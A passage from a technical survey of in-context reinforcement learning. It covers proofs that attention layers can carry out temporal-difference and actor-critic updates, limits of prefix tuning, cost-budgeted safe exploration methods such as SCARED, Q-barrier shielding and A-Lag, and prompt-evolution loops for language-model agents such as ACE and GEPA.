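The error e_j is positive when the step goes better than the current estimate predicted, and the update then raises the estimate for that state. Here w is a list of numbers in the context or in the network's activations, while the network's weights θ stay fixed.

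Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, showed how a single attention layer can compute this. Each column of the input contains x_j, γx_{j+1} and R_{j+1} for one step, and the last column contains the number 1 and the current w_k. With suitable θ, the last column produces the query (−w_k, w_k, 1). Its product with column j is

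−x_jᵀw_k + γ x_{j+1}ᵀw_k + R_{j+1} = e_j.

The layer uses these products as attention scores, multiplies each by αx_j, averages the results and adds the average to w_k. The output is w_{k+1}, which the program appends to the input as a new token. Each generated token therefore holds the result of one update, much as a language model writes down intermediate steps. The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax.

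More tokens reduce the error only up to a point. With a suitably small α, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after k tokens satisfies

E(w_k) ≤ c · [(1 − αμ/2)^k · E(w_0) + ε²], where ε² is of the order of (d + log(1/δ))/n.

E is the squared error relative to the best answer that temporal-difference learning can reach with the given features, so the bound does not include the further error that poor features cause. μ and c are constants of the task, and the order of ε² omits logarithmic factors. The first term shrinks geometrically with each generated token. The second depends on the context length and does not change as the network generates more tokens.

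A coin-flip example shows where the error floor comes from. Suppose there is one state, each step pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and γ = 0.9. The true value is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. If the context contains 25 steps and 15 of them paid 1, the observed average is 0.6, and with α = 1 the estimate after k updates is 6 · (1 − 0.9^k). The estimate passes 5 after about 17 updates and then approaches 6. Further computation can't correct this error because the context doesn't contain the missing information. With 25 steps in the context, the typical error is 1, and reducing it to 0.1 requires 2,500 steps in the context.

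*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for softmax attention, which practical transformers use. In its construction each layer performs one update, so the number of layers, rather than the number of tokens, sets the number of updates. The error floor is of the order of √(log(1/δ)/n). Quadrupling the context halves the error, which is the same rate as before because the error here is not squared. The theorem requires that the context visit every state and that more than (1 + γ)/2 of the attention from each state go to earlier visits to that state. This threshold is 95% for γ = 0.9 and 99.5% for γ = 0.99. In a grid of 100 evenly visited cells, reaching 95% requires a cell's attention score with itself to exceed its score with any other cell by about 7.5.

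*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) covers improving a policy as well as evaluating one. Liang and Lai constructed a linear-attention layer that performs one update of either SARSA, which learns the value of each action, or an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy and a value estimate together. A program then uses the output to choose actions, records a new trajectory and feeds it back to the frozen network. In the actor-critic version, the program also calculates, outside the network, how each recorded action's probability depends on the policy's parameters. When Liang and Lai replaced these calculations with simpler features, the trained network no longer reproduced the exact update.

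### Existing weights and weights that training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, and training may never reach them. The theorems differ greatly in how much they add on this point:

| Work | What the forward pass can compute | What the theorems add about training |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, Bai and Mei | Approximations of LinUCB, Thompson sampling and UCB-VI | The best-fitting network imitates its expert, given enough data |
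| Wang and colleagues | One temporal-difference update per layer | The weights minimise several training losses |
| Xie, Chandra and colleagues | One temporal-difference update per generated token | The weights minimise a training loss as the number of tokens grows |
| Xie, Chen and colleagues | One softmax-weighted update per layer | The weights minimise a training loss as context and depth grow |
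| Liang and Lai | One SARSA or actor-critic update | Training converges if it starts close enough to the right weights |

LinUCB and UCB-VI are standard algorithms that explore by favouring actions whose value is still uncertain. Wang and colleagues call the construction by Lin, Bai and Mei overly complicated and point out that nobody has shown that it can be learned. The guarantee about the best-fitting network doesn't show this either, because it assumes that training finds the best fit.

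The results in the middle rows are stronger but incomplete. Training could stop at a weight setting that minimises the loss, but other settings may minimise it too, and training can get stuck before it reaches any of them. Wang and colleagues also proved that the estimates approach the true values as layers are added, but only for a prompt that lists every state with its transition probabilities, which a real agent would have to learn from experience.

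Experiments give some evidence that training finds such weights. Xie, Chandra and colleagues trained all the entries of their layer on 5,000 random versions of a small standard problem, and the predicted pattern of large and near-zero weights appeared on average over ten runs. The softmax network of Xie, Chen and colleagues developed a similar pattern, and its attention concentrated on matching states during training, as their theorem requires.

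Only Liang and Lai proved that training converges. Their network is trained to reproduce the correct SARSA or actor-critic update, so it learns to imitate an algorithm rather than discover one from reward. The proof also requires sufficiently varied training tasks, linear attention and starting weights near the solution, though small random starting weights were enough in their experiments. After training on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, the frozen network closely followed the original algorithms on 100 new tasks. Networks with a single head of softmax attention did not match the algorithm, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the transformers used in practice.

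### What a prompt can express

The theorems so far allow the network's designer to choose the weights, but a user can usually change only the input to a network that someone else trained. Prefix tuning places learned vectors before the input. These vectors need not correspond to any words, so a written prompt can't achieve anything that they can't.

In 2023, Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved a limit on this method in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. In one attention layer, let t be the output for some token without a prefix. Adding a prefix vector changes it to

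t′ = (1 − β) t + β v,

where β is the share of attention that goes to the prefix and v is the prefix's value vector. Attention weights add up to one, so the prefix reduces all the other weights by the same factor. If a token gave 60% of its attention to one earlier token and 30% to another, a prefix that takes half of the attention leaves 30% and 15%. The ratio is still two to one. Fine-tuning can change that ratio, whereas the prefix can only mix in something from outside. A longer prefix offers more vectors to mix in but does not alter the ratio.

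An experiment with a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order illustrates the limit. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix tuning did not. When the transformer had learned several tasks in pretraining, however, a prefix could select one of them. This agrees with the results for robots and game players, whose prompts worked best when they drew on a skill already in the weights.

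The theorem holds exactly for a single layer. In a deeper network, the prefix changes the input to later layers, which can change how those layers distribute their attention. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a deep network could learn a new task from its prompt. A later section covers limits on suppressing a behaviour.

In February 2024, the same three researchers proved a result that sounds like the opposite. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, they showed that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. The head needs specially chosen weights, and the prefix serves as a lookup table. Each entry pairs a point p_i with the desired output y_i, and for an input x the head returns roughly

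Σ_i y_i · exp(λ p_iᵀx) / Σ_i exp(λ p_iᵀx).

With a large λ, nearly all the attention goes to the entries closest to x. The two results are compatible. The prefix still can't change how the input tokens distribute attention among themselves, but that is no longer necessary because the prefix contains the answers.

The price is length. For sufficiently smooth functions on a sphere of dimension m, their proof gives a sufficient prefix length of the order of

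(1/ε)^(4m² + 14m + 10),

where ε is the permitted error. For m = 10 the exponent is 550. This is an upper bound, and a cleverer construction might need much less. But some rapid growth is unavoidable when the prompt has to specify an arbitrary function, since a function of m inputs that can vary freely at a scale of ε has about (1/ε)^m independent values.

The simulated cheetah's state has 20 numbers, so a table with ten levels for each number would have 10²⁰ entries. Prompt-DT needs only a few steps because its prompt selects a speed and does not have to specify a whole policy.

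## Keeping a frozen agent within a safety budget

The regret bounds in the previous section concern only reward, so an agent could satisfy them while repeatedly crashing into obstacles on the way to the goal. To rule this out, researchers give each step a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for each collision. They also set a cost budget δ, the maximum total cost the agent may incur in one episode. A Markov decision process with these two additions is called a constrained Markov decision process.

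For frozen agents, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as

maximise E[Σ_k G(τ_k)] subject to E[G_c(τ_k)] ≤ δ for every episode k = 1, …, K.

Here τ_k is the agent's k-th attempt at a task absent from pretraining, G(τ_k) is its return and G_c(τ_k) is its total cost. The condition applies to every episode because the agent learns while deployed. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can make its early mistakes, such as collisions, in a simulator, but this agent knows least about the task during its first attempts, when collisions already have consequences.

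The condition limits only the expected cost, so a single run can go far over budget. With a budget of 5, an agent meets the condition if it incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 50 in the tenth, because its expected cost is exactly 5. Similarly, within an episode, a policy can keep to its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

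### Hazards the agent cannot see

Moeini and colleagues built five test environments. SafeDarkRoom is a 9 × 9 dark grid with 25 hidden obstacles, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on one. In Point and Car, simulated robots without a range sensor look for a hidden goal among hidden obstacles in continuous space. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the agent earns reward by running but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit it hasn't been told.

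In all five, the agent can locate a hazard only by incurring a cost, so the budget is partly an allowance for exploration. If the 25 obstacles were spread evenly over the 81 cells, ten steps onto new cells would hit about three of them. An agent with a budget of 1 would have to spread its exploration over many episodes.

The grid and navigation tests also avoid the weakness, described earlier, of letting an agent reach held-out goals by interpolating between training goals. The probability of a goal or obstacle at distance d from the centre is proportional to e^(−αd) in training and to e^(αd) in testing. Moeini and colleagues proved that the two distributions separate completely as α goes to infinity, but they used α = 0.5, where the distributions still overlap. At that value, a corner cell is about a tenth as likely to hold the goal as a cell next to the centre in training, and about ten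 times as likely in testing. The test layouts can therefore occur in training, but only rarely. The running tasks are easier in this respect, because their new speed limits come from the training range.

### Training the agent to read its budget

SCARED, Moeini and colleagues' method, is a form of reinforcement pretraining built on AMAGO. At every step, the agent receives its history and the remaining budget, which is δ minus the cost so far in the episode. Pretraining samples a new budget with each new task, so the network learns to act under both tight and loose budgets.

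The usual way to train under a constraint is to charge the agent a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost over the budget. A separate price for each episode would fix the number of episodes in advance, and the prices for later episodes would get fewer updates. SCARED therefore uses one price for all of them. Let g_k = E[G_c(τ_k)] − δ be the amount by which episode k exceeds the budget. Pretraining alternates between improving the policy π on

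E[Σ_k G(τ_k)] − λ Σ_k max(g_k, 0)

and updating the price by

λ ← max(λ + η · max_k g_k, 0),

where η is a step size. Suppose that the budget is 5 and four successive episodes have expected costs of 9, 6, 4 and 2. The first two exceed the budget by 4 and 1, so the penalty is 5λ, and the worst episode raises λ by 4η. Without the cut-off at zero in the penalty, the unused 1 and 3 in the later episodes would cancel most of this, and the agent could make up for reckless exploration by being careful afterwards.

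A fixed point is a policy and a price that these two steps no longer change. Moeini and colleagues proved that the policy at any fixed point keeps every episode's expected cost within δ and earns the highest return possible under that condition. Conversely, every optimal policy forms a fixed point with a high enough price. A finite price is enough because the penalty for exceeding the budget only has to outweigh the extra return. If an extra unit of cost adds at most 0.2 to the return, any λ above 0.2 outweighs that gain. The proof assumes that some policy can meet the budget, and that the constrained problem has the same optimal value as its version with prices.

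The theorem does not show that training ever reaches a fixed point, and the program estimates the expected costs from individual recorded episodes. More importantly for a frozen agent, training can measure g_k only on the training tasks. A policy at a fixed point keeps to the budget on average over those tasks, but the proof does not extend this to a new layout with its obstacles near the edge.

The behaviour largely carried over in the experiments. Return rose and cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments, and a larger budget led to a higher return.

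The main comparison was with Safe AD, which applies Algorithm Distillation to the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that penalizes cost during training. Safe AD takes a requested return as input as well as the remaining budget. It did nearly as well as SCARED in the grid. But in Ant its cost rose and its return fell over the episodes, and in the navigation tasks its return improved but its cost did not fall. Moeini and colleagues suggest that the histories would have to cover very many combinations of return and budget. Safe AD had already used about 4 million environment steps for the grid, compared with about 1 million for SCARED.

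### Baselines that update their weights

Moeini and colleagues also tested two methods that update the network's weights on each new task. MAML trains initial weights from which a few updates should be enough to learn a new task, and in this test its objective also penalised unsafe behaviour. It did not achieve safe and successful adaptation in any environment. SafeMeta, which uses a formula to compute a safe policy update in one step, earned higher returns in the running tasks but did not reduce its violations. Neither method changed its behaviour when the safety budget changed.

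This is weak evidence against weight updates in general. The networks in both baselines received no input from earlier episodes, so past collisions could affect them only through a few weight updates, while SCARED could look up every collision in its context. The experiment can't separate the effect of updating weights from the effect of having no memory, because no agent in it had both weight updates and memory. The networks may also have differed greatly in size. The paper describes the baselines' 205,510 parameters as comparable to SCARED's, but elsewhere puts SCARED's transformer at about 6 million.

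None of the three studies of frozen agents in this section compares its agent with the algorithm in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026), which may be a stronger competitor than the methods they tested. The paper gives a safety proof for the test phase and reports higher rewards than earlier safe methods on grid navigation.

### Checking each action against the remaining budget

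For a SCARED agent, the budget is only one more input, and the frozen policy may still favour an action that is likely to overspend it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added an explicit check, which works as follows at each step:

1. The network encodes the history and current state as a vector z.
2. The program lists the possible actions. If actions are continuous, it samples eight candidates from the policy.
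3. For each action a, four cost critics predict the total cost from now until the end of the episode. The program keeps the highest prediction, Q(z, a), to guard against underestimates.
4. The program multiplies the action's probability by exp(−max(Q(z, a) − B, 0)), where B is the remaining budget, rescales the results to add up to one, and samples an action.

Suppose 3 units of budget remain. The policy gives probability 0.8 to a shortcut predicted to use 5 units and 0.2 to a detour predicted to use 2. The detour keeps its weight of 0.2, but the shortcut's weight falls to 0.8 × e^(−2), or about 0.11, so the agent takes the shortcut 35% of the time. With 6 units left, both actions fit the budget, and the agent takes the shortcut 80% of the time. When candidates are sampled from the policy, the program omits the policy's probabilities because the sampling already reflects them.

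Kwon and colleagues call B − Q(z, a) the barrier margin of an action. Let V(z) be the lowest predicted cost among the candidates. Their theorem bounds the best margin available after one step:

B_{t+1} − V(z_{t+1}) ≥ B_t − Q(z_t, a_t) − Δ_t − L · ε.

The first error term, Δ_t, measures how far the critic underestimated the cost:

Δ_t = max(c_{t+1} + V(ẑ_{t+1}) − Q(z_t, a_t), 0),

where c_{t+1} is the cost of the step and ẑ_{t+1} the network's prediction of the next vector. In the other error term, ε is the largest distance between predicted and actual vectors, and L limits how quickly the predicted cost changes with z.

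For example, suppose 5 units of budget remain and the chosen action has a predicted cost of 4, so the margin is 1. The step then costs 2, and the lowest predicted cost of continuing is 3. These add up to 5, so the estimate of 4 was too low by 1 and Δ_t = 1. The remaining budget of 3 equals the predicted cost of continuing, so the margin has shrunk to 0, as the theorem allows.

These losses add up over an episode. If the initial margin is not negative, an episode can exceed its budget by at most the sum, over all steps, of both error terms and the difference between the chosen action's predicted cost and the lowest one available. With a combined loss of 0.1 per step, an episode of 75 steps could exceed its budget by up to 7.5. The theorem does not guarantee that the errors are small. In a related check that discounts later costs, the critic's estimates were high enough on only 70.5% to 89.9%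 of steps, depending on the environment.

Kwon and colleagues state that their analysis does not certify the safety of the running agent. The program in their experiments is also more permissive than the one in the theorem, because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing it with an action's predicted cost. With 10 units left, for example, an action with a predicted cost of 12 incurs no penalty.

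Their constraint is also weaker than SCARED's, because it limits the average expected cost over all K episodes. With a budget of 3 and ten episodes, an agent could incur a cost of 21 in the first episode and 1 in each of the others, which would meet the average limit but violate SCARED's condition. In Point and Car, the shielded agent incurred more cost than plain SCARED at first, but less from the third episode in Point and from the second in Car.

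Overall results with the shield were better than SCARED's in most environments. In SafeDarkRoom, the average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90 and the average cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87. In Ant, the return rose from 248 to 324 and the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. In HalfCheetah, the cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return also fell, from 253 to 154. Budgets there ranged from 0 to 5, so SCARED's average cost was already below the average budget. The shield gave up a lot of return for cost reductions that many of the budgets did not require. Kwon and colleagues link this to the network's predictions of the next state, which were least accurate in HalfCheetah. In about a fifth of the decisions made with budget remaining, no candidate passed the check, and sampling 16 candidates instead of eight did not help.

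Some of the improvement came from training rather than from the check. The networks that support the shield are trained along with the policy, partly by predicting what happens next. Removing parts of the method in SafeDarkRoom gave these averages:

| Version | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 0.625 | 1.660 |
| Extra prediction training, no check | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| Check, no extra prediction training | 0.770 | 1.747 |
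| Both | 0.898 | 0.920 |

The extra training alone produced about two-thirds of the gain in return but made the agent less safe. Cost fell well below SCARED's only when the agent had both the training and the check. The check presumably needs the training because its cost estimates depend on the quality of z.

Taking the remaining budget into account also helped. In a simpler version of the system, Kwon and colleagues replaced the check with a penalty on all predicted cost, regardless of how much budget was left. The return fell from 0.769 to 0.633, and the cost rose slightly.

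The benefits did not last in long deployments. Kwon and colleagues ran the Point and Car agents, which had trained on contexts of about 20 episodes, for 100 episodes and kept the context window at its trained length. Between the 20th and the 100th episode, the return in Point fell from 0.64 to 0.34 and the cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5. In Car, the return fell from 0.91 to 0.05. A frozen agent that stays within its budget for 20 episodes can therefore become much less safe later, even though its weights and the rules of the task have not changed.

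### Adjusting a penalty after each episode

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, first changes Safe AD's training data. It replaces PPO-Lagrangian with a hand-designed teacher that explores more when more budget remains and avoids places where it has incurred a cost. Once the teacher has found the goal or exceeded the speed limit, an expert takes over. Each history has its own randomly chosen budget, which nearly doubled the return in the navigation tasks compared with giving every history the same large budget. But the teacher went over budget in 5% to 33% of its episodes, depending on the environment and the expert, so a network that only imitates it will probably do so too.

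Their second change, called A-Lag, acts after training. An extra output of the network predicts ĉ(a), the immediate cost of each action, and the program changes the frozen policy's probabilities to

π_λ(a) ∝ π_θ(a) · exp(−λ ĉ(a)).

Suppose the policy gives probability 0.7 to an action with a predicted cost of 1, and 0.3 to an action with a predicted cost of 0. At λ = 1, the first action's weight is 0.7 × e^(−1) = 0.258, so its new probability is 0.258 / (0.258 + 0.3), or about 0.46. At λ = 2, its weight is 0.095 and its probability is about 0.24.

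The price starts at λ = 0. After each episode, the program compares the actual cost with the budget and sets

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η · (G_c(τ_k) − δ) / B_max,

limited to the range from 0 to λ_max. B_max is the largest budget in the environment's range. In this study's version of the dark grid, B_max is 15 and both η and λ_max are 1. If the agent incurs a cost of 8 in its first episode with a budget of 5, λ rises to 3/15 = 0.2, which lowers the costly action's probability in the example from 0.70 to 0.66. Since λ can't exceed 1 there, the probability can't fall below 0.46. The other environments have limits of 10 or 30.

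SCARED adjusts its Lagrange multiplier only during pretraining, whereas A-Lag adjusts its multiplier, λ, at test time. The network's weights stay fixed. λ is a number in the surrounding program, separate from both the weights and the context, and it changes how the program uses the network's output. The agent as a whole therefore adapts through both its history and λ. The program resets λ to zero for the next deployment.

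Kwon and colleagues proved that for a fixed history, the expected predicted cost falls at a rate equal to its variance as λ rises:

d/dλ E[ĉ(a)] = −Var(ĉ(a)).

A higher λ therefore never increases the expected predicted cost of the next step, and it has no effect if all the available actions have the same predicted cost. The actual cost of an episode may still rise, because different actions lead to different situations. The prediction covers only one step, so an action that has no immediate cost but leads into a field of obstacles receives no penalty. The Q-barrier's critics, by contrast, are trained to predict such later costs. λ also rises only after an episode has gone over budget, so A-Lag adds no protection in the first episode.

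The results below are averages over three training runs, with Safe AD's figure first and A-Lag's second. This version of Safe AD also learned from the new teacher. Excess cost is the average of max(G_c − δ, 0) over all episodes, so an episode within its budget counts as zero.

| Environment | Final return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 / 0.832 | 3.85 / 3.45 | 22.9% / 18.0% | 0.60 / 0.39 |
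| PointGoal | 0.173 / 0.164 | 10.04 / 9.69 | 13.9% / 13.7% | 4.20 / 3.88 |
| CarGoal | 0.489 / 0.461 | 14.77 / 11.80 | 20.7% / 16.4% | 5.84 / 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 / 218.5 | 3.70 / 3.59 | 12.3% / 15.8% | 2.46 / 1.99 |
| Ant | 350.9 / 286.4 | 5.55 / 4.08 | 35.6% / 18.4% | 2.17 / 2.23 |

A-Lag had the lower mean cost in all five environments, but also a lower return in four. Its cost advantage depends on the training data. When Kwon and colleagues varied the share of histories from the stronger expert, A-Lag had the lower mean cost in 16 of 25 combinations of environment and share.

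λ also doesn't explain every difference in the table. With λ held at zero, the A-Lag network in Ant had a mean cost of 3.54 and went over budget in 21.0% of episodes. Since its policy is trained in the same way as Safe AD's, most of the apparent improvement in Ant may be chance variation between training runs. Adjusting λ reduced the share of episodes over budget to 18.4% but raised the mean cost to 4.08. The effect of λ is clearer in CarGoal, where adjusting it lowered the mean cost from 14.28 to 11.80 and the share of episodes over budget from 20.1% to 16.4%.

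Kwon and colleagues include the weight-updating baselines only for context, because the baseline results come from an earlier study with a different protocol. In the running tasks, SafeMeta's return stayed near 210 at a mean cost of about 2.5. Both frozen agents had returns close to that in HalfCheetah, but at a higher cost, and their returns in Ant were much higher. SafeMeta did not improve over the episodes, but these figures don't support a general claim that reading a history is safer than updating weights.

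### How often and how far over budget

Earlier studies of frozen agents mainly measured safety by mean episode cost. Kwon and colleagues argue that this can hide violations when budgets differ between deployments. In Ant, where budgets were spread evenly from 0 to 15, Safe AD's mean cost of 5.55 was below the average budget of 7.5, but Safe AD still went over budget in more than a third of its episodes. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD but went over budget more often.

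The violation rate, which is the share of episodes over budget, can mislead as well. It is related to the excess cost by

excess cost = violation rate × average overspend in a violating episode.

In Ant, A-Lag broke the budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%. But A-Lag overspent by about 12 per breach and Safe AD by about 6, so the average overspend across all episodes was about 2.2 for both. Whether A-Lag is safer depends on the kind of harm. If any breach ends the deployment, A-Lag is safer because it has about half as many breaches. If damage grows in proportion to the overspend, the two are about equally safe, and if it grows faster, A-Lag may be worse.

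The difference is even larger for the Constrained Decision Transformer, a version of Decision Transformer that takes a cost budget as input. In Ant, it exceeded the budget in 36.4% of episodes, almost the same rate as Safe AD, but its excess cost was 40.5. The violating episodes therefore exceeded the budget by about 111 on average.

The strongest claim made for SCARED is Moeini and colleagues' report that the highest episode cost tracked the budget closely, "with nearly all episodes respecting the specified budget". They took the highest-cost episode for each test task, then averaged these maxima over the tasks. If a task's maximum is within the budget, so are all its other episodes, but averaging across tasks loses this guarantee. With a budget of 5, maxima of 3 and 7 on two tasks average exactly 5, although the agent broke the budget on one of them. The average can therefore follow the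 budget closely even if the agent exceeds it on many tasks.

The claim may still be right. In the Q-barrier experiments, SCARED's average cost in SafeDarkRoom was 1.66, with budgets between 1 and 15, which leaves a lot of room in most deployments. But how often SCARED goes over budget, and by how much, is unknown. Moeini and colleagues report neither figure, and Kwon and colleagues left SCARED out of the A-Lag comparison because it trains by interacting with its environment, while A-Lag learns from fixed recordings.

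A budget also treats all costs as interchangeable, which is more appropriate for motor wear than for collisions with people. A harm that must never happen needs a budget of zero, but the Q-barrier agent exceeded its budget mostly when the budget was close to zero. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) instead use the probability that the agent will avoid unsafe regions indefinitely. The agent learns to estimate this probability from its physical state and its beliefs about the task.

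Another option is to turn the budget into a limit on each step. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) covers agents that continue to train, and its simplest such limit is the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. With 6 units and 30 steps left, no step may use more than 0.2 units. If a collision uses 1 unit, this limit forbids every collision, even though the budget would cover six. In a grid with hidden obstacles, a frozen agent could be sure of obeying the limit only by staying on cells it already knew to be free.

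## Instructions and examples written for language-model agents

The agents in the previous section received their safety budget as a number. An agent built on a language model can also read advice, and a language model can write that advice after reading a record of the agent's attempts. Most methods of this kind repeat the same loop while the acting model stays frozen:

1. The agent attempts one or more tasks, and a program records what it does. Researchers call one complete, scored attempt a rollout.
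2. The environment, an automatic test or a person gives feedback, such as a score, an error message or the correct answer.
3. A language model reads the record and the feedback, and writes a diagnosis of what went wrong.
4. It proposes an edit to the agent's instructions.
5. The program tests the edited instructions and keeps them if the scores improve. Some methods leave this step out.
6. The agent reads the new instructions on later tasks.

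A correct diagnosis of one failed attempt can still lead to a bad rule. Suppose an office agent tries to email a video, and the mail server rejects the file as too large. The model that writes the instructions adds "Always compress attachments", and the agent's second attempt succeeds. The next task is to send a form to a tax office that accepts only PDF files. The agent follows the rule, sends a ZIP file and fails at a task it would have completed without the rule.

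Suppose also that 20% of the agent's tasks involve an oversized file, and that the rule fixes all of these. On the other 80%, which the agent would otherwise complete, the rule causes a failure 30% of the time. The rule therefore lowers the success rate by 4 percentage points (0.2 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.04). A small test can easily miss this. If the program retests the rule on the failed task and two others drawn at random, the total score rises about two times out of three. A better rule would tell the agent to compress an attachment only if the server rejects it as too large.

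### Learning from failures and successes

Many of these methods originate in Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) describe it as a feedback loop in which the agent analyses a failed attempt in words and uses the analysis in its next attempt at the same task. If the analysis produces an overly broad rule, the rule does little harm, because the agent applies it only to the task it came from. But the agent carries no lessons over to new tasks, and it can't always retry a failed one. For example, a mistake in cooking may use up the ingredients.

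In *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared Reflexion with several methods that carry experience over to other tasks. The acting model was GPT-4.1 mini. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the agent completed 75.4% of tasks without any of these methods and 64.9% with Reflexion. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Reflexion raised the share of successful purchases from 30% to 45%, the best result of any method. The agent could not retry a task within a round, which may have put Reflexion at a disadvantage.

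A program can also save the agent's successful runs and show it those most similar to the current task as demonstrations, instead of writing advice. Shalev and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Sarukkai and colleagues that does this. It needs no diagnosis, and every stored example has worked at least once. However, a raw run takes up a lot of context and includes details that matter only for the original task. Agent Workflow Memory therefore condenses successful runs into general sequences of steps. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, it reached 95.5% on ALFWorld but only 33% on WebShop.

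Their own method keeps a library of facts, decision rules, step sequences and reusable skills. It scores each entry by

f = (s + 1) / (u + 2),

where u is how often the agent has used the entry and s is how many of those attempts succeeded. A new entry starts at 0.5, and one with two successes in eight uses has a score of 0.3. The program removes low-scoring entries once they have had enough use. An entry gets credit for any successful attempt in which it was in the context, even if it contributed nothing. The best version of the library reached 96.3% on ALFWorld and 42% on WebShop, but these figures are somewhat optimistic because the test results themselves determined which version was best.

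The value of written rules also depends on the feedback used to write them. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this on 97 bank customer-service tasks. The agent attempted each task four times and could search its stored rules during the last three attempts. In one condition, it learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and after a failure it could record only what to avoid. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With the open model Mistral Large, the success rate was 1.6 times the baseline in the first condition and 2.6 times in the second.

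The corrections contained solutions to tasks the agent would soon face again. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent stores and applies a known solution more than how well its rules carry over to new tasks. Even so, 62 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved remained unsolved in all four rounds with corrections. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system.

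### Keeping detail as the notes grow

Notes that serve many tasks have to grow, and rewriting them can erase useful content. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites all the agent's notes. The agent was tested on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and payments. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent without notes.

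To avoid complete rewrites, the ACE method stores the agent's notes as a playbook of separate entries, each with counters for how often it was helpful or harmful. One model attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into new entries. An ordinary program adds these to the playbook and merges entries with nearly the same meaning. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so no stronger model supplied the lessons.

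ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the second model had access to the correct answers, and to 57.2% when it had only signals such as whether the code ran. Filling the context with worked examples gave 46.0%. Updating the playbook entry by entry accounted for much of the gain. On the benchmark's normal tasks, the average was 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% when a model rewrote the whole playbook, and 70.3% with entry-by-entry updates.

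Missing feedback hurts accuracy more when a task has no built-in check. On two sets of questions about financial reports, ACE raised average accuracy from 69.1% to 81.9% when it had the correct answers. When it learned during the test without those answers, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% on the calculation set but fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on the set that asks for the correct label for each number.

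Occasional bad lessons did less harm. On the labelling questions, Zhang and colleagues instructed the second model to produce harmful lessons at fixed intervals. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful lessons and 76.1% with one every fifth step. It fell below the unaided model's accuracy only when every step had a harmful lesson.

A person can read such text and delete a bad rule, which is much harder to do with weights. One AppWorld prompt that Zhang and colleagues reproduce includes a general strategy for splitting bills between roommates that specifies the description "I paid for cable bill." This description would mislabel a request for a share of the rent. Like the rule about attachments, this one turns a detail of one task into advice for all similar tasks.

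ACE writes entries using a fixed procedure. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that also revises this procedure as it learns, and reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

### Evolving a prompt

A program can also treat the instructions as a whole and search for a better version. This is the prompt-tuning problem from the section on recorded trajectories, with the restriction that the prompt must be readable text. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed their method for systems with one or more modules, each with its own prompt. One module might write search queries, for example, and another might summarise the results. The algorithm has six steps:

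1. The program divides the available tasks into a feedback set and a validation set. It starts a pool of candidates with the original system and scores it on the validation set.
2. It picks a candidate from the pool by the rule below and chooses one module to edit, taking the modules in turn.
3. It runs the candidate on three feedback tasks and collects the full records, the scores and any text feedback, such as compiler errors.
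4. A language model reads this material with the module's current prompt and writes a new prompt.
5. The program runs the same three tasks again. If the average score has improved, it adds the new candidate to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set. Otherwise it discards the candidate.
6. It returns to step 2 until the rollout budget runs out, then outputs the candidate with the highest average validation score.

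The rule in step 2 keeps specialists in the search. For each validation task, the program finds the candidates with the top score. It drops any candidate that another one matches on every task and beats on at least one. It then picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that candidate has the top score. Suppose that candidate A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, B solves only task 4, and C solves tasks 1 and 2. The program drops C because A solves both of C's tasks and also task 3, then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. A search that always edited the best candidate would never build on whatever lets B solve task 4.

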